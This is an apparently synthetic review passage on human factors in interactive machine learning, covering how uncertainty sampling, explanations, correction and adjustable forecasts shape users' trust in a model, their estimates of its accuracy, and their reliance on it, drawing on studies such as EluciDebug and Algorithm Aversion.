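In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning* (Tegen, Davidsson and Persson, 2023), 18 volunteers labelled pictures of cats and dogs. In half of the sessions, the program showed them only the pictures it classified with low confidence. It was correct on 64% of these and 85% of those it held back. A volunteer who generalised from the pictures shown would have underestimated the program's overall accuracy by only about 8 points (0.38 × 21), because it showed 62% of all the pictures. Each program started with no training, so some of the 21-point gap may reflect early pictures, when its confidence and accuracy were both lower. The researchers didn't ask the volunteers how accurate they thought the program was.

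### Trust after a run of hard cases

*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) tested whether hard cases lower people's trust. The researchers first asked a separate group to tell similar dog breeds apart in photographs of varying sharpness. They used the share of people who labelled each photograph correctly as both a simulated classifier's confidence on that photograph and its probability of getting it right.

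In the main experiment, 605 people each reviewed the classifier's labels on 25 photographs, believing that they were training it. They then waited about 10 seconds for a supposed update, but the classifier never learned anything. In the second round, they accepted or changed its labels on 25 new photographs, which included both easy and hard cases for everyone. The groups differed in which photographs they reviewed in the first round and in what they could see of the classifier's confidence.

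| Training photographs | Labels changed afterwards | Trust in individual labels (1–7) | Trust in the system at the end (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-confidence | 22% | 5.23 | 3.98 |
| Random | 17% | 5.68 | 4.50 |
| All high-confidence | 11% | 5.89 | 4.87 |

Two more groups saw a random selection sorted by confidence, in one direction or the other, and ended with about as much trust as the random group. (The statistics for final trust imply more than 605 people, so the researchers may have included some they had meant to exclude.)

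Showing users low-confidence photographs instead of random ones lowered their final trust by roughly 0.4 times the typical spread of scores, about as much as redrawing boxes did in the 2020 face experiment. A real active learner that uses uncertainty sampling might lower trust further, because it would pick the most uncertain items first, whereas the low-confidence photographs here made up about half of the collection.

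But the lower trust may have been justified. The classifier's average confidence in the three sets of photographs was 82%, 71% and 81%, so on a typical mixture it would have been wrong about 22% of the time. People who trained it on hard cases later changed 22% of its labels, while those who trained it on easy cases changed half as many. The second group may have over-trusted it, but the paper doesn't report how many of the changes were right, so we can't tell. The researchers also didn't ask people to estimate the classifier's accuracy as a percentage, so we don't know whether they generalised from the hard cases or just found the system annoying.

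Some participants saw how confident the classifier was about each training photograph, as a percentage or a chart, but this didn't restore their reliance on it. Among people who trained the classifier on low-confidence photographs, those who saw a percentage later changed 22% of its labels, and those who saw no confidence information changed 20%. The information could have helped users realise that they were seeing the classifier's hardest cases, but they couldn't tell from it how many easy ones they hadn't seen.

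### Adding explanations to the questions

Ghai and colleagues used a real model that retrained after every answer. Their participants read profiles from census data and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group gave answers without seeing the model's prediction. A second group saw the prediction and confirmed or rejected it. The third also saw a bar chart of the five features, such as occupation, that had influenced the prediction most. Each group had only 12 people.

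Each participant taught two models, in random order, by answering 20 questions for each. The early model had learned from two examples, and the late model from about 200.

| | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on separate test data, after the 20 answers | 64% | 80–81% |
| Agreement, people who saw predictions only | 58% | 56% |
| Agreement, people who also saw explanations | 63% | 60% |

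The late model was about 16 points more accurate, but participants agreed with it slightly less often. As a model improves, the questions on which its predictions are still uncertain get harder, so a user who counts disagreements may not notice any improvement. Participants who took their rate of agreement with the late model as its accuracy would have underestimated it by 20 to 25 points. Only 55% to 59% of their answers about the profiles in the late model's questions were correct, so many of the errors they thought they had found weren't errors.

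Explanations seem to have helped people tell the two models apart. Trust increased more from the early model to the late one among people who saw explanations than among those who saw no predictions (p = 0.03). Predictions alone had no such effect. The bar chart may have helped because a sensible reason is evidence of a good model even when the answer is uncertain.

The explanations also had drawbacks. Average mental workload was 3.0 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.1 to 2.3 for people who saw no predictions, although the increase was clear in the statistical model only among those who knew something about AI. People who disliked effortful thinking were less satisfied. Compared with seeing predictions alone, explanations also increased over-reliance among the people least able to spot errors. Those who had done badly in a practice task became more likely to accept wrong predictions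 (p = 0.05), while those who had done well became less likely to.

These results are only suggestive because the study had so few participants. Ghai and colleagues tested whether three personal characteristics changed the effects on several outcomes, so some of the p-values just below 0.05 could be due to chance. They measured trust in deploying the model, but not perceived accuracy.

### Mistakes that never reach the user

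Uncertainty sampling can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the photo program recognises the first cousin by his red coat, and he lent the coat to the second cousin one winter. The program misnames every picture from that winter with 99% confidence, so it never sends them for review. Researchers call such confident mistakes "unknown unknowns".

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, argue that explanations can make this problem worse. Each question comes with a prediction and an explanation, from which the user builds a story about the model. If the questions don't cover the model's worst faults, those faults will be missing from the story too. The paper uses the term "narrative bias" for the resulting gap between the model's apparent and real performance.

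They measured this gap in simulations on 15 real datasets. With uncertainty sampling, the questions made the model look worse than it was on 12 of them. The researchers then added hidden faults by reversing the labels in 10 of 100 clusters of similar examples, and gave those examples 25 times the normal weight to represent costly mistakes. With these faults, the questions made the model look better than it was on all 15. (Only the direction of these results is easy to interpret, since many of the reported gaps are larger than the scale should allow.)

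Their remedy is to let users choose the examples with the help of a global explanation, a summary of how the model behaves across all inputs. In each round, the program condenses the model into a short list of rules, usually between five and 30. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicted death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose blood level of an enzyme was above a certain threshold. A doctor who sees that the rule is wrong can supply the case of a patient who contradicts it, and the model learns from that example. In the photo program, users would immediately see the fault in a rule that assigns every red coat to one cousin.

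In the simulations, this method found mistakes that uncertainty sampling missed. On an artificial dataset with many hidden clusters, the resulting model scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for uncertainty sampling. But all the users were simulated and programmed to recognise bad rules. Real users might misread a rule or get tired of checking them. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge the extra effort and suggest switching between questions that the model chooses and examples that the user chooses.

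The remedy could also make users trust the model too little. On many of the datasets, every example that the simulated users supplied was a mistake by the model. A person who finds only mistakes may think the model is terrible, especially if errors stand out in her memory. The list of rules might prevent this by showing her how much the model gets right, but the experiment didn't test that with real users.

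### Which way the sample misleads

A queue of low-confidence outputs can make a model look worse or better than it is, depending on where its errors are. If the model is usually less confident when it is wrong, the queue will contain more than its share of errors, and users who judge the model by the queue will underestimate its accuracy. The queue can make the model look better overall only if the outputs it leaves out have a higher error rate than those it includes, or much more serious errors.

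Both problems can occur together. Suppose 500 of the 9,000 pictures that the program didn't send come from the winter of the borrowed coat, and it misnames all of them. Its overall accuracy falls from 95% to about 90%. The user still estimates 65%, which is about 25 points too low, but she doesn't know that the program is always wrong about that winter. She could check far too many ordinary pictures and none of the winter ones.

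Users also have to see the model's predictions and generalise from them. Someone who only supplies names never sees which guesses were wrong. If a user browses the albums as well as checking the queue, she will see many correct names, which should bring her estimate closer to the truth.

### What each correction costs

The effort each correction takes also matters, because users who are shown many errors have many corrections to make. In their experiment on video descriptions, Shahriari and colleagues compared this effort across four ways of giving feedback. They analysed answers from 136 people, who each had half an hour to check up to 100 descriptions. Half of the descriptions contained errors.

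Yes-or-no answers were fastest, followed by selecting the wrong words. Replacing words and writing free text took much longer. The researchers scored quality mainly by how many parts of a description, such as the action or the object, a person had handled correctly. Free text scored highest overall, but in the last quarter of the session its quality fell sharply, below that of selecting or replacing words. The other three methods didn't differ significantly. However, a yes-or-no answer could only score 0 or 1, so the scores aren't fully comparable.

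The researchers then used the feedback to train two models to judge whether a description was accurate:

| Feedback used in training | Accuracy, LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy, Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

The test used only 10 videos, so the smaller differences may not replicate. The models also received people's feedback along with each description, so their scores partly reflect how well they could interpret that feedback.

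Shahriari and colleagues didn't measure trust, perceived accuracy or mental models, but the drop in quality suggests one way people could misjudge a system. If tired reviewers overlook more errors, they may think the system is improving when it isn't.

### Showing accuracy beside the queue

A fair display would show users how the system performs on items it didn't choose. The simplest way is to check a random sample and show the result next to the queue. The photo program might display "right about 95% of a random sample of 400 pictures" and, below it, "right about 65% of the pictures sent to you, which are the ones it finds hardest". Each picture in the sample needs only a yes-or-no answer. The margin of error would be about four points with 100 pictures and about two with 400.

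Designers could also estimate accuracy from the queue itself. Farquhar and colleagues correct the selection bias by giving more weight to items that were unlikely to be selected. This works only if every item has some chance of selection, so a program that always picks the most uncertain item would have to pick one at random now and then. It should also score each prediction the model made before learning the answer. Otherwise, the estimate will overstate the model's accuracy on new items.

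A random sample can reveal confident mistakes too, but it will often miss rare ones. If the coat had caused errors in only 50 of the 10,000 pictures, a random sample of 100 would have about a 60% chance of including none of them. Finding such faults requires a more targeted search, such as checking the model's rules.

Some evidence suggests that people pay attention to accuracy figures, but there is less evidence that the figures help them. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that both stated and observed accuracy affect people's trust, and that the effect of stated accuracy can depend on the accuracy people observe. A user who reads "95%" but keeps seeing errors may therefore discount the figure. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that stated accuracy had significant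 but small effects. In their supplementary results, it accounted for 3.5% of the variation in reported trust and less than 1% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model or switched to its answer.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's accuracy without necessarily improving how they relied on it.

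These experiments didn't test whether showing an accuracy figure beside a queue of uncertain items helps users judge the system. An experimenter could test this by repeating the dog-breed task with the low-confidence and random groups, and showing half of each group the classifier's accuracy on a random sample. Everyone would then estimate its accuracy on the photographs they had seen and on the whole collection. If the figure helps, people in the low-confidence group who see it should give higher and more accurate estimates for the whole collection than those who don't, but similar estimates for the photographs they saw. They should also be better at deciding which labels to change.

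## Explaining and correcting together: studies in which understanding improved

Three studies led by Todd Kulesza tested people's understanding of how a system worked, not their estimates of its accuracy. People who got fuller explanations generally understood the system better, though it is less clear how much correcting it helped.

### Learning how a music recommender works

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people an internet radio program called AuPair to use for five days. Users started a station by naming an artist, and AuPair played songs by similar artists. They could correct it by rating a song, saying it was too mellow, or setting rules for the whole station, such as never playing anything from the 1980s, and these corrections changed what AuPair played.

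Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on how to use AuPair. Thirty people, chosen at random, had another 15-minute lesson on how it worked, including how it determined that two artists were similar and where it got the words it used to describe music. This knowledge was useful because a rare term such as "Merseybeat" steers the program better than a common one such as "oldies".

The researchers tested everyone's mental models after the lesson and again on the fifth day. Each of six questions described a goal, such as hearing more music like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. They scored the answers as follows:

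soundness = sum of (correctness × confidence) over the six questions

Each answer's score is its correctness (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) multiplied by the person's confidence, which runs from 1 to 4 depending on how many answers they could rule out. Someone with four right answers at a confidence of 3 and two wrong ones at a confidence of 2 scores 12 − 4 = 8, on a scale from −24 to +24. A confident misconception therefore lowers the score more than a bad guess does.

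The people who had learned how AuPair worked scored higher on both days, by roughly 0.8 times the typical spread of scores on the first day and 1.0 times on the second. Neither group's average changed significantly in between. The other group's understanding hadn't noticeably improved after five days with a working system that responded to their corrections. But their average confidence in their account of how it worked rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as the 5.3 in the group that had the extra lesson.

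It is harder to say whether understanding AuPair helped people adjust it. Only the listener can judge a radio station, so the researchers asked people whether adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort and how satisfied they were with the playlists. The extra lesson made no significant difference to satisfaction. People whose soundness scores rose most over the five days were more likely to say the effort had been worthwhile (p = 0.041), but the rise explained only 7% of the variation in their answers.

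In the group with the extra lesson, people whose scores rose more also tended to use AuPair's controls more (a correlation of 0.39). There was no such link in the other group (0.01). Kulesza and colleagues argue that using the controls didn't improve understanding, because otherwise the link would have appeared in both groups. But with about 30 people in each group, a difference this large between the correlations could arise by chance (p is about 0.13). Or the lesson may have helped people learn from their own adjustments, which would produce the same pattern.

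### How complete and how faithful an explanation should be

Most products can't give each user a personal lesson, so the explanation has to come from the program. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) compared explanations that differed in how much of a system they covered (completeness) and how truthfully they described it (soundness).

Seventeen people each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and were asked after every song why the system had chosen it. The system found 15 listeners with similar tastes, took 20 artists they liked, and picked songs using 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no tests. The most faithful explanations showed a sample of these trees, while the least faithful replaced them all with one test of a single feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations included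 all 15 listeners and a diagram of the whole process, and the least complete included five listeners and no diagram.

The researchers counted each person's correct statements about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones, and scaled the result from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from people who received complete and faithful explanations. People who received faithful but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest scores. Those who received complete but oversimplified explanations had the second-highest average, but this group included the three people who trusted their explanations least. One of them couldn't see why loudness kept coming up.

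These comparisons are only suggestive because each group had just four or five people. The task was also to listen and explain, not to correct the system. People with better mental models were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the songs, so understanding a system may not raise people's opinion of it.

### Correcting an email classifier's reasons

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a system that combines explanations with corrections. It looks like an ordinary email program with a folder for each topic, and it works in four steps.

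1. Predict. A Naive Bayes classifier decides whether each message is about hockey or baseball, and shows how confident it is.
2. Explain. When the user opens a message, EluciDebug shows the words that influenced the prediction, with the most influential in the largest type. A bar chart shows how many messages are in each folder, because the classifier favours the fuller one. Another chart lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each sport.
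3. Correct. The user can drag a word's bar up or down, add or remove words, or file a message in the right folder. She can't edit the folder sizes directly, but they change as she files messages.
4. Update. EluciDebug recalculates all its predictions at once. Arrows show which numbers have risen or fallen, and messages whose predicted topic has just changed get a grey background. An undo button reverses changes to the words.

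For a message that contains one word the classifier knows, the calculation is:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (word's share of hockey text ÷ word's share of baseball text)

In an invented example, a user has filed eight messages under hockey and four under baseball, so the odds that a new message is about hockey start at 2 to 1. The only word in it that the classifier knows is "stanley", which makes up 10% of the known words in the hockey messages and 2.5% in the baseball messages. That is four times as much, so the odds rise to 8 to 1, and the classifier is 89% confident that the message is about hockey. If the user drags the hockey bar up until "stanley" counts as 20%, the odds double to 16 to 1 and the confidence rises to 94%. Every other message containing "stanley" also moves towards hockey, including baseball messages from a colleague called Stanley.

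Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience took part in a test of EluciDebug. They had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 used a version with no explanations and no way to edit words, so they could only file messages.

| Average per person | EluciDebug | Comparison version |
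|---|---|---|
| Messages filed | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | Not possible |
| F1 of the classifier they used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 after retraining on all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Mental-model score (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines the share of messages labelled as hockey that are about hockey with the share of hockey messages that the classifier finds. EluciDebug's users achieved a higher F1 with about 108 corrections each than the others did with 182, and each of their corrections improved the classifier about twice as much.

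Part of this advantage arose because the comparison version could use only ten automatically chosen words. When the researchers retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the messages people had filed, the comparison group's classifiers performed better, but its members had filed almost four times as many messages. After the same number of corrections, the comparison group never did better than EluciDebug's users.

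### What the mental-model test measured

To test understanding, Kulesza and colleagues showed people three short messages about swimming and tennis and said that a classifier had learned only from these. People then predicted how it would label 12 new messages and explained why. A researcher who didn't know which program each person had used scored only the explanations, so people got no credit for lucky guesses.

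EluciDebug's users scored 52% higher than the comparison group, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from words that happened to appear in the training messages but have no obvious connection with either sport. On these, EluciDebug's users averaged 6.8 out of 8, against 2.8 for the comparison group. On words with an obvious connection, the averages were 7.3 and 6.7, which is not a significant difference.

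However, only EluciDebug's users had a chart of the classifier's words beside them during the test. They could look up the less obvious words, while the others had to work out that such words mattered. The test therefore shows that people could use the chart, but not that they learned much they could apply without it. Being able to use the chart is still useful, because the real program always shows it. Giving both groups the chart, or neither, would have shown how much people learned from half an hour of correcting.

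The chart didn't show how folder sizes affect predictions, and EluciDebug's users did poorly on that part of the test. They averaged 1.8 out of 8, compared with 0.6 in the other group (p = 0.099), and most people in both groups got none of these questions right.

The researchers also report that people with higher mental-model scores built better classifiers (a correlation of 0.28), but they calculated this across both groups together. EluciDebug's users did better on both measures, and by a rough calculation, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3. The result therefore isn't evidence that people who understood their program better also corrected it better than others using the same program.

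### Agreeing with a system's reasons

An experiment can't show whether correcting adds anything to explanation if the two always come together. In *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload Through Interactive Process*, Kim, Koh and colleagues (2020) gave explanations to all 24 participants. They used a film recommender that showed how strongly features such as genre and actors had influenced each recommendation. Half of the participants could change these weights with sliders, while the other half could only click "Like" or "Dislike".

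Kim and colleagues report that understanding improved significantly only among people who could use the sliders. But they measured understanding by asking people whether each of ten explanations was correct and how confident they were, from 1 to 9. Agreeing raised the score and disagreeing lowered it, so someone who understood that the program was recommending comedies for a bad reason would lose points for disagreeing with the explanation. Using the sliders could also raise scores without improving understanding, because someone who had just turned up the weight for superhero films would agree that she liked them.

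The researchers then combined this score with the number of recommendations people liked. Their published formula is so steep that it turns any positive total for agreement into almost 1 and any negative total into almost 0. If they used it as printed, anyone who agreed with the explanations on balance got a combined score almost equal to their number of likes.

The sliders also weren't the only difference between the groups. In the group without sliders, clicking "Dislike" halved all the weights for that film, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. These participants were changing their recommender too, but had little chance of working out how. The study suggests that people agree more with a system's reasons when they can edit them, which is different from knowing how the system works.

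### What was different about the face experiments

People who redrew boxes around faces ended up with a lower opinion of the detector, while EluciDebug's users understood their classifier better. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Face detector | AuPair | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did corrections change the system? | No | Yes | Yes |
| When could users see the effect? | Never | In later songs | At once |
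| Did users learn how it worked? | No | Half did, in a lesson | Yes, from the program |
| What did researchers measure? | Estimated accuracy and trust | Knowledge of how to steer it | Knowledge of why it made predictions |

Explanations have the best evidence for improving understanding. The AuPair researchers assigned the extra lesson at random, and everyone could correct the program, so the lesson must have caused the difference in understanding. Explanations can also help people who can't correct the system. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, asked people to play a computer game in which they could hand some of their soldiers over to an AI agent. Explanations of the agent's behaviour improved players' understanding of it and their scores. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

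Real updates alone don't seem to be enough, since half of AuPair's users had them for five days and learned little about how it worked. Updates might still help people who have an explanation to test against what they see. None of these studies compared real updates with simulated ones while keeping the explanations the same, and none varied how quickly the effects appeared.

How much correcting helped is also uncertain, because the EluciDebug experiment had no group that saw the explanations but couldn't edit anything. Smith-Renner and colleagues varied explanations and feedback separately in their email experiments, but they only asked people whether they understood the classifier. That isn't enough to show that they did, because people in the AuPair study grew more confident without learning much.

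The studies measured different things, which may explain more than any of this. The EluciDebug and AuPair studies don't report what percentage of the time people thought the system was right, and the face experiments didn't test whether people knew how the detector worked. A user of EluciDebug might know exactly why it misfiles Stanley's messages about baseball and still think it is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 85%. She would be good at choosing which messages to check but too pessimistic about the rest.

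The 2026 experiments with textbook passages came closest to filling the gap, since people saw a classifier's key words, edited them and estimated its accuracy. But the classifier never changed, and the experiments didn't test what people had learned about it. A better experiment would use EluciDebug and divide people into four groups that see explanations, edit words, do both or do neither. Everyone would estimate the classifier's accuracy on messages they hadn't seen and then explain its predictions without a chart.

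### Fixes that help only where the user is looking

Seeing the effect of a correction immediately can also mislead people if the correction improves the examples on the screen but not the rest. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested this with 25 researchers and students who had experience of machine learning. Each worked on a model trained on 400 film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative.

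The program showed participants 56 words, one at a time, with examples of how reviewers had used each word. It also showed how well the model would do with and without that word on a separate set of 100 reviews. The participant decided whether to keep or remove the word, and the model retrained before the next one appeared. Finally, the researchers tested each model on 2,500 reviews not used in these decisions.

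| Average F1 | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| On the 100 reviews used for feedback | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| On 2,500 other reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

Participants got feedback reporting a four-point gain, but the models improved only on the reviews that the feedback covered, not on new ones. The drop on new reviews was not significant (p = 0.23). The average and spread given in the paper suggest that it should have been, so one of these figures may be wrong.

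This is overfitting, in which a model adapts to the quirks of a particular set of data. Removing a word might, by luck, correct the model's classification of two of the 100 reviews, which raises the score by about two points. If a user keeps many such changes, the lucky gains add up on those 100 reviews but not on other reviews.

A participant who believed the final score would have overestimated the model's F1 by about 0.04, whereas error salience predicts an underestimate. We don't know whether any participants believed it, because Wu and colleagues didn't ask them to estimate the model's performance. Participants may have been sceptical, since they rated the importance of the scores at only 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own knowledge of the words, and about half of the words they removed had scores in favour of keeping them.

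The participants edited words and never fixed individual misclassified reviews. The researchers tested that approach only in simulations. A program found the review that the model had got most badly wrong, changed words until the model labelled it correctly, and kept the changes if they passed a further test. Across many datasets and types of model, this produced no significant overall improvement or harm, and it did about as well as two other ways of choosing edits.

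The amount of training data mattered more. In the simulations, edits tended to help models trained on 500 examples and hurt those trained on 5,000. EluciDebug started with ten messages, so its users were editing words when their knowledge was most likely to help. Its comparison group eventually filed enough messages to build a better classifier without editing any words, which fits this pattern.

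Unlike the participants in this experiment, EluciDebug's users could also see the reasons behind each prediction. Wu and colleagues accept that explanations might lead to better edits, but they criticise EluciDebug for not setting aside messages to check whether edits work more generally.

The same problem could affect an accuracy figure shown beside a queue of corrections. If the photo program is right about 95% of a random sample, and its owner adjusts it until the figure reaches 97%, some of that gain may apply only to that sample. She would need to test the program on a fresh set of pictures before she could trust the new figure.

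## Adjusting forecasts and recommendations: studies in which control increased use

Knowing how accurate a system is doesn't always persuade people to use it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to bet money on it than people who had not seen its forecasts. In three of the four experiments, this was true even of people who had seen the model beat a human forecaster.

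The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts slightly. This seems to conflict with the 2020 face experiment, in which people who corrected a system thought less of it.

### Seeing a model make mistakes

In one of the 2015 experiments, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. Some first saw 15 of a model's forecasts with the right answers, some made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the answers, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own, with $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model was the better choice, because people's own errors were about 20% larger.

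Afterwards, people estimated how often the model came within five percentiles. Those who had not seen it perform said about 47%, those who had seen only the model perform said 28%, and those who had compared its performance with their own said 37%. The true figure was about 18%, since the model would have earned $1.78 on average from ten forecasts. Seeing the model's errors made people's estimates more accurate but led them to make a worse choice.

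Their estimates didn't improve on every measure. In another experiment, 1,036 people ranked US states by number of air passengers. The model's forecasts were off by about 4.3 places on average. People who hadn't seen how well either they or the model forecast estimated the model's error at 5.1 places, while those who had seen both estimated it at 6.5. But the second group estimated their own error at 8.3 places, so on average they still correctly judged the model to be better.

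Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive a human's mistakes more easily than a machine's. Their participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may be one reason.

### Being allowed to change the forecasts

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high-school students had scored on a mathematics test, again as percentiles. Participants saw nine facts about each student. The researchers told them that a model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid them more for smaller errors.

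Before making 20 forecasts, most participants chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose it. The table shows how many participants chose the model.

| Changes allowed | First experiment (288 people, in a laboratory) | Second experiment (816 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 71% |
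| Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | Not tested | 68% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, a limit of two percentiles increased use about as much as a limit of ten. With roughly 200 people in each group, the stricter limit could still have reduced use by up to about 12 points compared with the looser one, but even then about half of the increase would remain. People also changed the forecasts by less than allowed, by an average of five percentiles under the limit of ten and 1.3 under the limit of two.

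People who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than those who couldn't. In the first experiment, the difference was nearly 0.6 times the typical spread for people who could adjust by up to ten percentiles. In the second, it was between 0.25 and 0.4 times the typical spread. Those allowed to adjust did better because more of them used the model, not because their adjustments improved the forecasts.

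A fourth group in the first experiment didn't have to choose; they saw all the model's forecasts and could change them as much as they liked. They also made smaller errors than the people who had to take the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, and no one in the fourth group had an average error above 28 percentiles.

Control also makes people more likely to use another person's forecasts. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, being able to change forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing a model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's from 21% to 41%.

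### More satisfied with forecasts that were no better

People in those experiments chose the model before using it. In a third experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people to one of three conditions for the first ten forecasts. Half had to accept the model's forecasts, a quarter could change them by up to ten percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely.

Before learning their results, people who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, by more than half a standard deviation. They were only slightly more confident that it had performed well, a difference that was not significant. Greater confidence would not have been justified, because people who could change the forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than those who had to accept them, and those with a limit of ten did no better than the model.

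An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* also reports that satisfaction fell less among people with control once they learned their results. The researchers left this finding out of the final paper because participants had already read about two other ways of working, which could have affected their ratings.

Everyone then chose how to make ten more forecasts. Of the people who had been able to change the model's forecasts, 30% now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept them. Having control may have improved the first group's opinion of the model. But the people who had to accept the forecasts made none of their own, so they didn't find out how hard the task was. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have overrated their own judgement as a result.

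The researchers asked participants about the model's accuracy and their own. In the first two experiments, they found no interesting differences between the groups' estimates, although control had greatly increased use. In the third, people who had been able to make changes rated the model's accuracy higher relative to their own. This was probably closer to the truth, since people who later relied on themselves were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, against 18.2 for those who relied on the model. The comparison between the model's accuracy and participants' own is hard to interpret, though, because someone who has moved the model's forecast by five percentiles may think of the result as her own forecast, and would be right to say its error was about the same as the model's.

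### Share prices and other kinds of control

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the experiment with 157 German students who forecast share prices averaging €100. When students could not change the program's forecasts, 44% chose them over their own. When they could change each forecast by up to €5, 69% chose the program's (p = 0.010).

| | Chose the program | Average error, everyone in the group | Average error, those who chose the program |
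|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 44% | €16.18 | €13.40 |
| Could change each forecast by up to €5 | 69% | €15.14 | €13.52 |
| Could change one of the program's inputs | 58% | €15.15 | €13.30 |

As in the earlier experiments, the changes didn't improve the forecasts, but the group did better because more people used the program.

Students in the last group could choose how much weight the program gave to market sentiment, one of four factors that affected the price. This didn't significantly increase use (p = 0.144). Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over results and that influence over the process isn't enough. The evidence for this is weak because the difference between 69% and 58% could easily be due to chance in groups of about 50.

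*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews studies in which letting people select a forecasting model raised satisfaction and reduced later changes to its forecasts. People don't always choose the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a tangible sense of control may do more than an explanation of how a model works to overcome people's reluctance to use it.

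Control can also make recommendations seem better. Parra and Brusilovsky (2015) found that users who could weight a recommender's sources rated its suggestions as more relevant. Those higher ratings may well be accurate, because a user who gives more weight to the source that matches her taste should get suggestions that suit her better. By contrast, the forecasters' changes left the model as accurate as before.

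### Why correcting faces had a different effect

The decision to use a system depends on the alternatives and on what the user can do about errors, as well as on the system's accuracy. A forecaster who can change a model's forecasts doesn't have to accept the ones she thinks are obviously wrong, so the model is more attractive to her even if her opinion of its accuracy stays the same. Participants in the face experiments didn't have to decide whether to use the detector, so those experiments can't show whether control would have made people more willing to use it.

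Honeycutt and colleagues distinguish shaping a system from repairing it, and changing a forecast is also closer to shaping. Someone who raises a student's forecast from the 60th percentile to the 65th doesn't know whether the model was wrong, and she may also adjust forecasts that were already close. In the third forecasting experiment, people learned only their average error after the first ten forecasts, so no particular failure stood out. Error salience therefore gives little reason to expect adjusting forecasts to lower people's opinion of the model.

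A person can use a system more than someone else does and still know less about its accuracy. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast sales and have access to the same program, whose forecasts are off by 18 units on average. Anna must use its forecasts unchanged or not at all. She knows its average error from checking its record, but she wrongly believes her own would be 16, so she never uses it. Ben can change each forecast by up to ten units. He thinks the program's average error is 25 and his changes reduce it to 15, so he uses it every day. In fact, his changes leave the average error at 18.

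| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the program's error (actually 18) | 18 | 25 |
| Uses the program | Never | Every day |
| Actual error of the forecasts they submit | 24 | 18 |

Ben's version produces better forecasts, but he has the less accurate picture of the program, which could hurt him later. A researcher who measured only use and satisfaction would miss this and conclude that his version was better. If his employer removed the ten-unit limit, Ben would probably make larger changes, because he thinks the program is often far off. In the third forecasting experiment, people who chose to make unlimited changes in the second round had average errors of 20.3 percentiles, compared with 17.9 for people who chose to make changes of up to ten.

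### Input that changes nothing

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, found that people were more satisfied with a social-media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Control can therefore raise satisfaction without improving the output.

In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023) found that input with no effect can also make people more willing to accept advice. They asked 28 people, mostly graduate students, to identify 24 birds with help from a simulated AI system. The participants knew little about birds, recognising on average fewer than one of five in a test beforehand.

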